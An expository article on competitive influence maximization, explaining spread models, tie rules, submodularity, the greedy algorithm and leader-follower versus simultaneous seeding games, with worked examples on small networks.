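# Competitive influence maximization: two players choosing seeds on a social network

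## What the competitive seeding problem asks

Competitive influence maximization is the problem of choosing whom to recruit first in a social network when a rival is recruiting on the same network. In the standard example, two firms, player A and player B, sell similar products. Each can give away a few free samples and hopes that the people who get them will win over their friends, who will then win over their own friends. A person who gets a sample is a *seed*, and the number of samples a firm can give away is its *budget*, written k. The same problem arises with rival political movements, and with a rumour and the campaign to correct it.

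Two products compete only if people choose one over the other. In *Maximizing Influence in a Competitive Social Network*, Carnes, Nagarajan and colleagues (2007) gave the examples of Nintendo's Wii against Sony's PlayStation 3, and Blu-ray against HD DVD. Few people pay for both, and people who have paid for one are slow to switch, even to something better. So the usual models assume that a person who adopts a product keeps it for good.

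### The problem as a formula

Treat the social network as a graph: a set V of people (nodes, in the literature) joined by links (edges). Add a rule for how adoption passes along links, a budget k for player A, and the set I_B of people whom player B has seeded. Player A's problem is then to

choose I_A from V \ I_B, with |I_A| = k, so as to maximize f(I_A | I_B).

Here f(I_A | I_B) is the expected number of people who end up with A's product, including A's own seeds, given B's seeds. It is an expected number because the spread usually involves chance, so the same seeds can produce different totals on different runs. V \ I_B is the set of people B has not already seeded.

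A line of four people shows how a competitor changes the problem. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 each know only their neighbours in the line, and adoption always passes along a link, one link per step. A firm with no competitor could seed any of the four and reach everybody. Suppose instead that B seeds person 1. If A seeds person 2, persons 3 and 4 follow, and f is 3. If A seeds person 4, A also gets person 3, but B reaches person 2 first, so f is 2. A therefore loses a quarter of the market by seeding person 4 instead of person 2.

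Carnes and colleagues suggest that A could learn I_B through market research or industrial espionage, and they picture a company that keeps its own plans hidden until launch day. Lin and Lui (2014), in *Algorithmic Design for Competitive Influence Maximization Problems*, offer a more ordinary case, in which a firm enters an existing market and the people who already own the older product serve as B's seeds. Carnes and colleagues also state a version in which some people cost more to recruit than others, so A has a budget instead of a fixed number of seeds.

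The formula does not specify what a person does when both products arrive at the same moment. The model therefore needs a *tie rule*, and different rules give different functions f.

The discussion so far treats B's seeds as fixed, like the structure of the network. If B takes A into account when choosing seeds, f becomes A's payoff function in a game, and B has a payoff function of the same kind. Most of the tools for either version come from the older single-firm problem.

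### One firm alone

Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson first asked which customers a firm should target to set off a large cascade of recommendations. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015, the full version of work that first appeared in 2003), Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos turned this question into an optimization problem: given a network and a number k, find the k seeds that maximize the expected number of eventual adopters. They write this expected number as σ(S) for a seed set S, and it equals f when there is no competitor.

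One of their two main spread rules is the *independent cascade*. The seeds adopt at the start. Each new adopter then gets one chance to win over each friend who has not yet adopted, and succeeds with probability p, which may differ from link to link. The outcome on each link is independent of the others. If an attempt fails, someone else may still win that friend over. The process stops when a step brings no new adopters.

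Consider a line of three people, a, b and c, with p = 1/2 on both links. Seeding a reaches a for certain, b with probability 1/2, and c with probability 1/4 because both links must work, so σ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. Seeding b reaches b for certain and each of the other two with probability 1/2, so σ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.

Nearly every later proof uses a second, equivalent description of this process. Each link is used at most once, so chance can decide the outcomes of all the links before the process starts without changing the probabilities. Each link is on with probability p and off otherwise, and the adopters are exactly the people whom some seed can reach through links that are on. In the three-person line, there are four equally likely outcomes. A seed at a reaches 3 people if both links are on, 2 if only the first is on, and 1 in the other two cases, which gives an average of 7/4, the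 same 1.75 as before. Carnes and colleagues use the same approach for two competing products, first drawing the links that are on and then letting both products spread over them.

With the links settled in advance, two properties of σ are easy to see. It is *monotone*, meaning that an extra seed never lowers the total. It is also *submodular*, the technical term for diminishing returns: a seed adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T,

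σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

This is because, in any one outcome of the coin tosses, adding v brings in only the people whom v can reach and the existing seeds cannot. The larger set T reaches everyone S reaches and perhaps more, so v adds at most as many people to T as to S. Since this holds for every outcome, it also holds for the average. In the three-person line, c adds on average 1.75 people to an empty set, 1 to the set containing only a, and 0.5 to the set containing a and b.

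Whether seeding has diminishing returns depends on the spread rule, and some plausible rules lack them. Suppose a person adopts only after two friends have. Seeding the first friend then has no effect on that person, but seeding the second makes them adopt. Kempe and colleagues prove that with fixed thresholds like this, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best seed set unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

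### The greedy algorithm and the 63%

Trying every seed set is impractical on a large network, since the number of ways to pick 50 seeds from 10,000 people has more than 130 digits. A fast exact method is also unlikely to exist because the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would prove P = NP.

A very simple procedure, the *greedy algorithm*, does work. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the person who gives the largest gain over the seeds already chosen, until the budget runs out. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that, for any non-negative function that is monotone and submodular, the result achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

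The proof is short. Say the best set of k seeds reaches OPT people, and greedy has so far built a set S.

1. Adding all k of the best seeds on top of S would bring the total to at least OPT, because σ is monotone.
2. Because σ is submodular, the gains those k seeds would make if each joined S alone sum to at least the gap, OPT − σ(S). So at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap.
3. Greedy takes the largest gain available, so it closes at least that much.
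4. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of it, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

Greedy can miss the best set. With two seeds in the three-person line, it picks b first, because b alone gives an expected 2 adopters and either end alone gives 1.75. It then adds a or c, for a total of 2.5. Seeding both ends gives 2 + 3/4 = 2.75, because b has two chances to adopt. Greedy gets 91% of the optimum here, above the 75% guaranteed for k = 2.

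The 63% guarantee holds even on the worst possible network. For the independent cascade, Kempe and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any better fraction on all networks is NP-hard. On large collaboration networks, their greedy algorithm significantly outperformed the obvious rules of thumb, which are to seed the people with the most links or the smallest average distance to everyone else.

Computing σ for even one seed set is intractable in general. It can be estimated by simulating the spread many times and averaging the results, but this weakens the guarantee by an arbitrarily small amount ε and takes a great deal of computing time. Much research went into reducing that time. Lin and Lui credit the breakthrough to Borgs and colleagues, whose algorithm is dramatically faster and keeps the guarantee. It picks people at random and traces the links backwards to find who could have reached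 them.

None of this automatically holds for two firms. The greedy algorithm's guarantee holds against a competitor only if f(I_A | I_B) is monotone and submodular in A's seeds. Whether it is depends on the spread rule and the tie rule.

### When B is choosing too

*Effectiveness of Centrality Measures for Competitive Influence Diffusion in Social Networks* (2025) separates research on competing campaigns into two kinds. In the first, a player chooses seeds in response to a seed set that is already given. In the second, all the players act strategically. The second kind requires some terms from game theory. The line of four people can illustrate all of them, assuming that adoption always passes along every link and a fair coin settles ties.

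A player's *payoff* is the expected number of people who end with that player's product. With A on person 2 and B on person 3, each payoff is 2. *Competitive Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Kearns, 2011) defines payoffs this way for two firms, Red and Blue, averaging over the randomness in the spread and any randomness in the firms' choices.

A *best reply*, called a "best response" in the literature, is the seed set that gives a player the highest payoff against given competitor seeds. If B holds person 1, A's best reply is person 2, for a payoff of 3. Carnes and colleagues pose the competitive seeding problem as computing a best reply.

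One player's best reply can make the other want to change seeds. For example, if B sees that A has chosen person 2, B would rather have chosen person 3. A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of definite seed choices where neither player gains by changing alone. A on person 2 and B on person 3 is a pure equilibrium. If A moves to either end, A's payoff drops below 2. If A joins B on person 3 and a coin decides who gets the seed, A still expects only 2. The same holds for B by symmetry.

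Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice. Players can instead use a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with set probabilities, for instance "person 2 with probability 1/2, person 3 with probability 1/2". The competitor may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. This includes seeding games, since a network has finitely many seed sets.

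Goyal and Kearns study a *simultaneous game*, in which neither player sees the other's seeds before choosing. The alternative is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the *leader*, chooses first, and the other, the *follower*, sees the leader's seeds before choosing. Suppose B leads on the line of four. If B seeds person 1, A can seed person 2 and win three-quarters of the market. If B expects a reply, it therefore seeds person 2 and keeps half.

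A game is *constant-sum* if the two payoffs always add up to the same number, so that whatever one player gains the other loses. The line of four is constant-sum because everybody ends up with one product or the other, so the payoffs total 4. *When not to target negative ties* (2025) similarly has two companies dividing vote shares on a network. A game in which links can fail is generally not constant-sum, because two firms that seed the same part of the network may reach fewer people between them than two firms that spread out, and then both can lose.

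Much of this comes from the theory of where to put shops. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) placed two sellers on a line of customers and argued that the second would set up as close to the first as possible, on the side with more customers, as A did with B's seed on person 1. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse later showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that this argument fails in Hotelling's own model, where the sellers also compete on price, but seeds have no prices. Hakimi moved the contest onto networks and split it into a leader's problem and a follower's problem. Maharaj (2026), in *The Facility Advantage in the One-Round Discrete Voronoi Game on a Line*, traces how computer scientists came to study much the same contest under another name.

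### A network of 18 people

A line of four people offers the players few interesting choices. The *18-person ring* offers more and is still small enough to work through by hand.

The network has six people in a circle, labelled v0 to v5, each linked to the next, with v5 linked back to v0. Every second person (v0, v2 and v4) is a hub with four extra friends, drawn outside the circle, who are linked only to that hub.

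The network has 6 people on the ring, 12 outside it, and 18 links. Each hub has six links, two along the ring and four to its own outer friends. The people between the hubs, v1, v3 and v5, have two links each, and the outer friends have one. In the worked examples, every link is certain to transmit, and influence travels one link per step. Chance matters only if the tie rule uses it or a player chooses seeds at random.

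## Deciding what happens when both campaigns reach the same person

Suppose A seeds the hub v0 in the 18-person ring and B seeds the hub v2. After one step, each player has six people: its hub, the hub's four outer friends and one person between hubs (v5 for A, v3 for B). Who gets the other six depends on how ties are settled. Both products reach v1 at step 1 and the third hub, v4, at step 2, and v4's four outer friends can get a product only through v4. If a coin flip settles each tie, A and B expect 9 people each. If a person who hears from both at once rejects both, A and B end with 6 each, and a third of the network has neither product.

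So the payoffs depend on the spread rule, including its tie rule, and on each player's goal, all of which the modeller chooses before either player picks a seed. The modeller has to base these choices on what is spreading, because they can't be worked out from the network alone. The independent cascade suits news or a cheap product, where one friend can be enough. Kempe and colleagues' other main spread rule, the linear threshold, adds up the influence of several friends, which suits an expensive or risky choice. Another assumption is that one product shuts out the other. *From Competition to Complementarity* (Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan, 2015) proposes a cascade that also covers products that help each other.

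### Copying a seed or copying a friend

Carnes and colleagues proposed two versions of the independent cascade for two products. In both, each person adopts the product that arrives first along the links that are on. The versions differ in what a person does when both products arrive at the same step.

In the *distance-based model*, the person picks one of the nearest seeds at random. Let d be the number of steps, along links that are on, from person u to the nearest seed of either player. Let n_A(u) and n_B(u) be the numbers of A's and B's seeds at exactly that distance. Then

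P(u adopts A) = n_A(u) / (n_A(u) + n_B(u)).

Seeds further away have no effect on u. A's payoff is the sum of these probabilities over everyone a seed can reach, averaged over the random links. Carnes and colleagues have in mind a product that people can get only from one of the original seeds.

In the *wave propagation model*, the person copies a friend. Write P(u) for the probability that u adopts A, with P = 1 for A's seeds and P = 0 for B's. If S is the set of u's friends who are one step closer to the seeds than u is, then

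P(u) = (sum of P(v) over all v in S) / |S|.

The calculation moves outward from the seeds one step at a time. This model suits a product that anyone can buy in a shop, where a friend supplies only the recommendation.

Carnes and colleagues show the difference between the distance-based model and the wave model with a person, v, who has two friends, x and y. Two of A's seeds have links to x, one of B's seeds has a link to y, and all the links are on. All three seeds are two steps from v, so the distance-based model gives v a probability of 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 of adopting A. In the wave model, x certainly adopts A and y certainly adopts B, so v adopts A with probability (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. A's second seed doesn't change v's probability in the wave model, because x would have adopted A anyway.

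In the ring, the distance-based model can give A to one of v4's outer friends while v4, that person's only friend, has B, because each outer friend draws separately from the nearest seeds. This is reasonable if the seeds hand out the product themselves, as with invitations to a private service, but hard to believe if people buy what they see their friends using.

### Cancelling, sharing and avoiding ties

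*A Note on Competitive Diffusion Through Social Networks*, by Alon, Feldman and colleagues, uses a much harsher rule. A person whom both products reach at the same step turns "gray", adopts nothing and passes nothing on. The number of friends on each side is irrelevant, so someone with three friends who chose A and one who chose B still turns gray. If both players choose the same seed, that person turns gray too. People whose only route to a seed runs through a gray person never hear of either product.

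This *cancellation* rule removes all chance from the game, and Alon and colleagues say they kept the model very simple to make the game theory easier. The rule describes shoppers poorly, since someone who hears about two phones on the same day seldom gives up on owning a phone. It is easier to defend for contradictory messages, which may leave a listener believing neither.

Enomoto, Hachimori and colleagues (2015), in *Pure-strategy Nash equilibria on competitive diffusion games*, set cancellation beside the rule of the *discrete Voronoi game*. Here each player chooses one person, everybody in the network goes to the closest player, and players at equal distance share a person equally. If C_v is the set of players closest to person v, player i's payoff is

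U_i = sum of 1/|C_v| over every person v with i in C_v.

Nobody drops out, so on a connected network the payoffs always add up to the number of people. Under cancellation they need not.

The two rules can lead to different play even on a simple line, where they differ only in what happens to a person midway between two players. Enomoto and colleagues give an example with five players on a line of nine people. If the players choose persons 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, no player can gain by moving under the equal split. The player on person 5 gets that person and half of each neighbour, for a payoff of 2. Under cancellation, that player loses both neighbours and gets a payoff of 1, but can raise it to 2 by moving to person 4.

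A modeller can also avoid ties by giving each link a random delay, drawn from a continuous distribution, and having each person adopt whichever product arrives first. The probability that two products arrive at exactly the same instant is then zero. Such delays are realistic, since some people mention a new product to their friends the same evening and others take a month.

Delays change the result for v, the person with friends x and y. Suppose each delay is exponential with the same average, so the next message is equally likely to arrive along any link still carrying one.

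1. At the start, three links are waiting: two from A's seeds to x and one from B's seed to y. With probability 2/3, x hears first.
2. In that case, x's link to v is in an even race with the link into y. A wins v at once with probability 1/2. Otherwise y also starts to persuade v, and the race between x and y is even. A's probability is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.
3. With probability 1/3, y hears first. A now wins v only if x hears before y persuades v, which has probability 2/3, and x then wins an even race. A's probability is 1/3.
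4. Altogether, A wins v with probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or about 61%.

Some situations call for a tie rule that favours one side. In *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (2011), He, Song and colleagues study a company or government that seeds the truth to stop a false rumour. They let the rumour win every tie, citing the finding in social psychology that people give more weight to negative information.

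For the same person v, with the same three seeds, the rules give these results:

| Tie rule | What v does | Probability that v adopts A |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | Picks one of the three nearest seeds | 2/3 |
| Random delays | Adopts whichever product arrives first | 11/18 |
| Wave | Copies x or y | 1/2 |
| Equal split between the players | Counts half for each | 1/2 (as a share) |
| B wins ties | Adopts B | 0 |
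| Cancellation | Adopts nothing | 0 |

### When the influence of several friends adds up

In the linear threshold model, the links into each person have weights that add up to at most 1. Each person draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and adopts once the total weight of the friends who have adopted reaches it. With a single product, adding seeds has diminishing returns if the thresholds are random, but not if they are fixed.

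*Threshold models for competitive influence in social networks* (Borodin, Filmus and Oren, 2010) proposes several natural two-product versions of the threshold model and shows that adding a second product can destroy the properties that the usual argument for the greedy algorithm relies on. It also proves that, for a broad family of competitive models, it is NP-hard to find a seed set within a factor better than the square root of the optimum. If the best seeds would win 10,000 people, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 100, unless P = NP.

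**Separate thresholds.** In one version, each person has one threshold for A and another for B, and each link has a separate weight for each product. The first product to reach its threshold wins the person, and a coin toss settles ties. *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models* (2022) treats Borodin, Filmus and Oren's competitive threshold model as the standard one. An extra A seed can never make A lose an adopter here, because A's weight counts only towards A's thresholds. But the number of A's adopters is not submodular because, as He and colleagues explain, one seed may keep B away from people whom only another seed can win for A.

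A network of six people can show this. B's seed, b, influences x, who influences y, but the link from x to y carries only B. A could seed z, who influences y through p and then q. Each link has weight 1 for any product it carries, so nothing depends on chance.

- If A seeds only x, A gets x and nobody else. B cannot get past x, but x cannot pass A on to y.
- If A seeds only z, A gets z, p and q. B reaches y at step 2, one step before A would.
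- If A seeds both, A gets x, z, p, q and y.

Seed x therefore adds 1 person to an empty set and 2 to a set that already contains z, which is the reverse of diminishing returns. This happens because of the link from x to y. If that link also carried A, x would win y without help and add 2 people in both cases.

The same example works as a cascade if the weights of 1 and 0 are treated as probabilities. It then bears on a conjecture by Carnes and colleagues that their results would still hold if each link had a different probability for each product. Borodin, Braverman and colleagues (2012), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Competitive Influence in Networks*, report that the 2010 paper on threshold models disproved this conjecture.

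In another version, a person decides to adopt one of the products once the combined weight of friends who have either one reaches a single threshold. The person then picks A or B with probability proportional to the weight of the friends who have it. Fotakis, Lykouris and colleagues point out in *Influence Maximization in Switching-Selection Threshold Models* that A's total can then lose both properties, so an extra free seed can even reduce it.

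For example, a person u might give weight 3/4 to B's seed and 1/4 to a person z. If A leaves z alone, u adopts B with probability 3/4 and otherwise adopts nothing. If A instead seeds s, whom z always copies, then one step after B's seed has had its effect, z has adopted A, and the extra weight makes u adopt in all the remaining cases. In those cases u chooses B with probability 3/4 and A with probability 1/4. The probability that u ends up with B therefore rises to 3/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 15/16, so A's new seed adds 3/16 to B's chance of winning u and only 1/16 to A's.

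Suppose u has 200 followers, who each give weight 1/2 to u and 1/2 to a person d, who adopts A a few steps later because of another of A's seeds. A follower ends up with A with probability 1/4 if u has B, 1/2 if u has nothing, and 1 if u has A. This probability averages 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 20/64 without s, and 15/16 × 1/4 + 1/16 × 1 = 19/64 with s. Adding s therefore loses A about 3.1 of the 200 followers on average. It gains A s, z and a 1/16 chance of u, or about 2.1 people, so the extra seed leaves A about one person worse off.

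Fotakis and colleagues found that a small change fixes this. All of a person's friends still count towards the decision to adopt, but only those who adopted at the latest step affect which product the person picks. They give the example of smartphones, where everyone who owns one may persuade you to get one, but the friends who bought most recently affect which one you get. In the example with u, z is the newest adopter, so u picks A in all the remaining cases and B stays at 3/4.

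This works in general because the model is equivalent to one in which each person keeps at most one incoming link, chosen with probability equal to its weight, and copies whoever is at the other end. A person adopts A if the trail of links leading back from them reaches an A seed before a B seed. An extra A seed can only add people whose trails did not already lead to A, and the more seeds A has, the fewer such people remain. Fotakis and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that diminishing returns can fail if the model is changed so that a friend's influence fades with time, or so that the choice between products is far from proportional.

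Borodin, Filmus and Oren also proposed the *OR model*, which does suit the greedy algorithm. Each product first spreads as if the other did not exist, and people whom both products have reached then choose between them. Suppose they choose by tossing a coin. In any one outcome of the spread, a person A reaches is worth 1 to A if B does not reach that person and 1/2 if B does. A's seeds cannot change those values, so A's payoff is the total value of the people it reaches, and extra seeds bring diminishing returns for the same reason as in the single-firm problem. The drawback is that neither player can block the other's spread. The model is realistic for two films that people hear about for weeks before deciding, but much less realistic for a product that people buy as soon as a friend recommends it.

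### A star under two tie rules

Most of these differences are small for any one person, but the tie rule has a large effect on the game in a star, where one centre is linked to 17 people who have no other links. The two players each choose one seed at the same time. Carnes and colleagues assume that the two seed sets never overlap. That is reasonable for a player who can see the rival's seeds, but in a simultaneous game both players may choose the same person.

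Suppose a coin flip settles every tie, including when both players choose the same seed. If both choose the centre, the winner of the flip gets all 18 people, so each player expects 9. A player who switches to a leaf (one of the outer people) gets only that person. If the other player chooses a leaf, a player gets 17 people by choosing the centre, but expects only 9 by choosing a leaf. Both players therefore choose the centre, whatever they expect the other to do.

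Now suppose that a shared seed cancels, as in Alon and colleagues' model. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B chooses the centre | B chooses a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses the centre | 0, 0 | 17, 1 |
| A chooses a different leaf from B | 1, 17 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose the same leaf, both get 0. In the stable outcomes, one player chooses the centre and gets 17 people, and the other chooses a leaf and gets 1. The player with 1 person would get 0 by moving to the centre and still get 1 by moving to another leaf.

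Nothing in the game determines which player gets the centre, and each would like the other to give way. If they cannot coordinate, they may choose at random. In one equilibrium, each chooses the centre with probability 273/290, about 94%, and otherwise picks a leaf at random. Both then choose the centre most of the time, and each expects slightly less than one person out of 18, compared with 9 under the coin-flip rule.

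### What each player is trying to win

The usual goal is to win as many adopters as possible, which suits a company that earns the same amount from each customer however well its rival does. With this goal, the equal split makes the game constant-sum on a connected network. Borodin, Braverman and colleagues note that in both of Carnes and colleagues' models, the total number of adopters does not depend on which player owns which seeds. The total can still depend on which people are seeds, so those games are generally not constant-sum.

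A player may care more about its lead, meaning its own adopters minus the rival's. If players A and B have a and b adopters, their payoffs are a − b and b − a, which add up to zero under any spread and tie rules. This payoff suits rivals competing for a fixed advertising market, or any contest where losing a customer to the rival hurts as much as gaining one helps.

A government fighting a rumour may not care how many people repeat the correction, as long as few believe the rumour. Its goal is to *block* B, that is, to make b as small as possible. If B wants b as large as possible, payoffs of −b and b again add up to zero. If both players only want to block each other, the payoffs add up to −(a + b), which can change with the seeds.

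Blocking a rival can require different seeds from winning adopters. In the six-person network, a player with one seed who wants adopters should choose z, which wins three people. A player who wants to block B should choose x, which cuts B from three people to one. Seed x saves two people whether or not A has seeded z, so there are no increasing returns here. Xinran He and colleagues prove that blocking is submodular in general with separate thresholds, even though winning adopters is not. They also report that blocking need not be submodular in cascades where the two products have separate link probabilities, unless A's messages always succeed or both products have the same probabilities.

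In He and colleagues' simulations on a phone-call network and two networks of physics co-authors, seeding the people with the most links did essentially nothing to block a rumour, although the same method does moderately well at winning adopters. They argue that a blocker needs to know where the rumour starts, which a person's number of links does not show.

In an election, a player may only want to finish ahead. If a win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. This goal does not have diminishing returns. If A needs 10 of 18 people to win, a first seed that brings in 5 may change nothing, while a second that brings in 5 more decides the election. The average number of people won can also mislead. When both players choose the centre of the star, each expects 9 people whether the tie is broken by a coin flip or an equal split, but the coin flip always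 produces a winner, while the split is always a draw.

When everybody ends up with one product or the other, b is the number of people minus a, so winning adopters, increasing the lead and blocking the rival all favour the same seeds. Under cancellation these goals can favour different seeds, as they do on the star. The player with 1 person against 17 gains nothing by moving if only its own adopters count. If the lead counts, that player is 16 behind and can draw level by moving to the centre, where the two campaigns cancel. The same move turns a lost election into a draw. With either of these goals, the only stable choice of definite seeds is for both players to choose the centre, and then nobody adopts either product.

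## Deciding who chooses first and who sees what

Even when the network, spread rule, tie rule and goal are fixed, a player's problem depends on what it knows about the rival's seeds when it chooses. On the 18-person ring, with one seed each and ties split equally, A can win 11 people if it sees B's seed before choosing. A can expect 9 if neither sees the other's seed, and gets at most 7 if B sees A's seed before choosing.

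### The same payoffs, three problems

When A is the follower and knows B's seeds, it faces the original optimization problem of choosing I_A, within its budget, to maximize f(I_A | I_B). A needs to know the network, the spread rule and I_B, but not B's goals or how B chose its seeds. A does assume that B has finished choosing. Researchers still often state the problem this way. *Community-Based Efficient Algorithms for User-Driven Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks* (2025), for example, adds people who lean towards one product from the start, but still maximizes one side's spread for a given rival seed set.

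In the simultaneous game, A has no known I_B to put into the formula. Write R_A(I_B) for the set of A's best replies to I_B, and R_B(I_A) for B's best replies to I_A. A pure equilibrium is a pair of seed sets with

I_A in R_A(I_B) and I_B in R_B(I_A).

Here both players choose from all of V. Finding such a pair is an equilibrium problem, and there may be several such pairs or none. If the players draw their seeds at random from mixed strategies s_A and s_B, the condition on A becomes

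f(s_A | s_B) ≥ f(S | s_B) for every seed set S within A's budget,

and B must meet the same condition with its own payoff.

A player needs to know much more to play an equilibrium strategy than to respond as the follower. A has to know B's budget and goal, and has to expect B to reason the same way about A. If A has good reason to think that B always seeds the people with the most links, A should respond to that habit instead of playing the equilibrium strategy.

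In Goyal and Kearns's game, two firms that both know the whole network choose their seeds simultaneously. Each firm divides a whole number of seeds among the people and may put several on one person. If Red puts r seeds on someone and Blue puts b there, Red wins that person with probability r/(r + b). Red therefore wins with probability 2/3 if it places two seeds against Blue's one, and 1/2 if each places one.

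The leader's problem is different again. B chooses I_B knowing that A will see it and reply. If B's budget is k_B and g(I_B | I_A) is the expected number of people who end up with B's product, B must

choose I_B, with |I_B| = k_B, so as to maximize g(I_B | I_A), where I_A is in R_A(I_B).

B, the leader, has to solve A's whole problem to evaluate even one candidate seed set, which makes this a *bilevel optimization* problem. Salas (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* that the inner problem can be read as the leader's model of the follower. B's answer is therefore only as good as B's guess about A's budget and goal, while A needs no such guess about B.

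The leader's formula is ambiguous when A has several best replies that give B different payoffs. Suppose the network consists of the line of four people and a separate pair, p and q, who know only each other. B seeds person 2. A can seed person 3 and win persons 3 and 4, or seed p and win p and q. Both replies give A 2 people, but B ends up with 2 if A picks person 3 and 4 if A picks p. Salas describes two standard ways to resolve the ambiguity. The *optimistic* leader assumes that A will pick the best reply that is best for B, and so values person 2 at 4. The *pessimistic* leader assumes that A will pick the one that is worst for B, and so values person 2 at 2. The ambiguity does not arise in a constant-sum game, because replies that are equally good for A also leave B with the same amount.

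### One seed each on the ring

On the ring, a player who wins a hub also wins its four outer friends, unless either player seeds one of them. So a hub counts as 5 people, and each person between hubs counts as 1.

Suppose B has seeded the hub v0. A's options are:

| A's seed | People A wins | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 | v3, and the hubs v2 and v4 with all their outer friends | 11 | 7 |
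| v2 or v4 | That hub's group of 5, one person between hubs, and half of two ties | 9 | 9 |
| v1 or v5 | That person, the next hub's group of 5, and v3 | 7 | 11 |
| An outer friend of v2 or v4 | That hub's group of 5, and v3 | 6 | 12 |
| An outer friend of v0 | That person | 1 | 17 |

A's best reply is v3, on the far side of the ring. It has only two links, while each hub has six, but its links go directly to the two hubs that B has not taken. A reaches both at step 1, while B would need two steps.

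Suppose B expects a reply and seeds v1, which is between two hubs. A can seed v2 and win v2's group, v3, and v4's group, again 11 people. B gets the other 7: v1, v0's group, and v5. By symmetry, v0 is just as good a reply. If B seeds an outer friend instead, A takes that friend's hub and wins 17 to 1.

Every other person on the ring is in the same position as v0 or v1. The leader can therefore get at most 7, by choosing any of the six people on the ring, and the follower then gets 11. Moving first is a disadvantage here, even though the leader can choose anyone in the network.

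The same figures rule out a pure equilibrium. For any pair of choices, the two payoffs add up to 18, so at least one player gets 9 or fewer. That player could get at least 11 by switching to a best reply. If the players kept switching, their choices would cycle. B starts on v0, A replies with v3, B switches to v2, A to v5, B to v4, A to v1, and B returns to v0.

A player can escape this chase by being unpredictable. Suppose A tosses a fair coin between v0 and v2, and B does not see the result. A's payoffs are:

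| B's seed | If A is on v0 | If A is on v2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0, v2 or v4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| v1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| v3 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| v5 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| An outer friend of v0 | 17 | 12 | 14.5 |
| An outer friend of v2 | 12 | 17 | 14.5 |
| An outer friend of v4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

By tossing a coin, A expects at least 9 whatever B does. B can guarantee an expected 9 in the same way. Since the payoffs add up to 18, neither player can expect more than 9 against a rival who tosses a coin, so both players doing so is an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

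If the players choose seeds without randomizing, A can guarantee at most 7, and B can limit A to no less than 11. Randomizing brings both figures to 9. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomizing closes this gap in every two-player constant-sum game, as Conitzer (2016) recounts in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The common figure is called the *value* of the game.

Seeing B's seed before choosing raises A's payoff from 9 people to 11. B loses those 2 people, so it should be willing to give up as many as 2 to keep its seed secret until A has chosen.

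### Why a best reply can be a bad choice

Seed v3 beats v0 by 11 to 7, but it gets only 7 if B is on v2 or v4, because v3 is right next to B's hub and B is better placed for the other two. A best reply is chosen against one particular rival seed set, and it can do badly against others.

B may also have reason to choose a different seed. If B expects A to choose v3, B does better on v2, where it wins 11 instead of 7. If A moves second, it can ignore this because B has already given out its samples. In the simultaneous game, A can only predict B's seed, and a prediction is a poor basis for A's choice if it gives B a reason to choose differently.

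On the ring, no equilibrium uses v3, even with a small probability. Suppose B picks each of the three hubs with probability 1/3. This also guarantees B 9, so it is an equilibrium strategy for B. Against it, A earns (11 + 7 + 7)/3, or about 8.3, on average by choosing v3. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that equilibrium strategies in constant-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of A forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of B. Every seed that A uses in equilibrium must therefore earn A 9 against B's three-hub mix, which rules out v3.

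An equilibrium strategy, by contrast, can be much too cautious against a rival who has made a mistake. If B seeds an outer friend of v4, A wins 12 people by tossing a coin between v0 and v2. A follower who saw B's seed would take v4 and win 17.

### When the leader takes the best seed

The star of 18 people reverses the result of the ring. The leader takes the centre, the follower has to choose an outer person, and the leader wins 17 to 1. If the players choose simultaneously, each expects to win 9 people under the coin-flip rule.

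On the star, A loses by choosing second because B has already taken the centre, not because seeing B's seed does harm. Under Carnes and colleagues' formula, A cannot choose a person whom B has seeded. If both players could seed the centre, with a coin toss deciding between them, A would seed it too, and each player would expect 9 in either order of play. Choosing second gives A more information but fewer people to choose from. On the ring, the smaller choice doesn't matter, because A's best reply to any seed is a different person anyway, so the information decides the result.

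When the game is constant-sum and both players may choose anyone, seeing the rival's seeds never hurts the follower. The value of the game is the most that B can guarantee using any mixed strategy. If B leads and its seeds are visible, it is limited to pure strategies and cannot guarantee more than this value, so the follower gets at least the total payoff minus the value.

In *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network*, Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues (2017) found the same two forces in a model where two camps spend money on people to pull the average opinion their way. In the basic version, the order of play makes no difference, because money one camp spends on a person moves the average by the same amount whatever the other camp spends. The order matters when people have limited time for campaigners, so that the two camps' combined spending on each person is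 capped. The first camp can then use up the attention of the most influential people, as the leader does on the star. Going first becomes a disadvantage when the first camp is unsure how strongly people influence one another and the second camp knows by the time it chooses.

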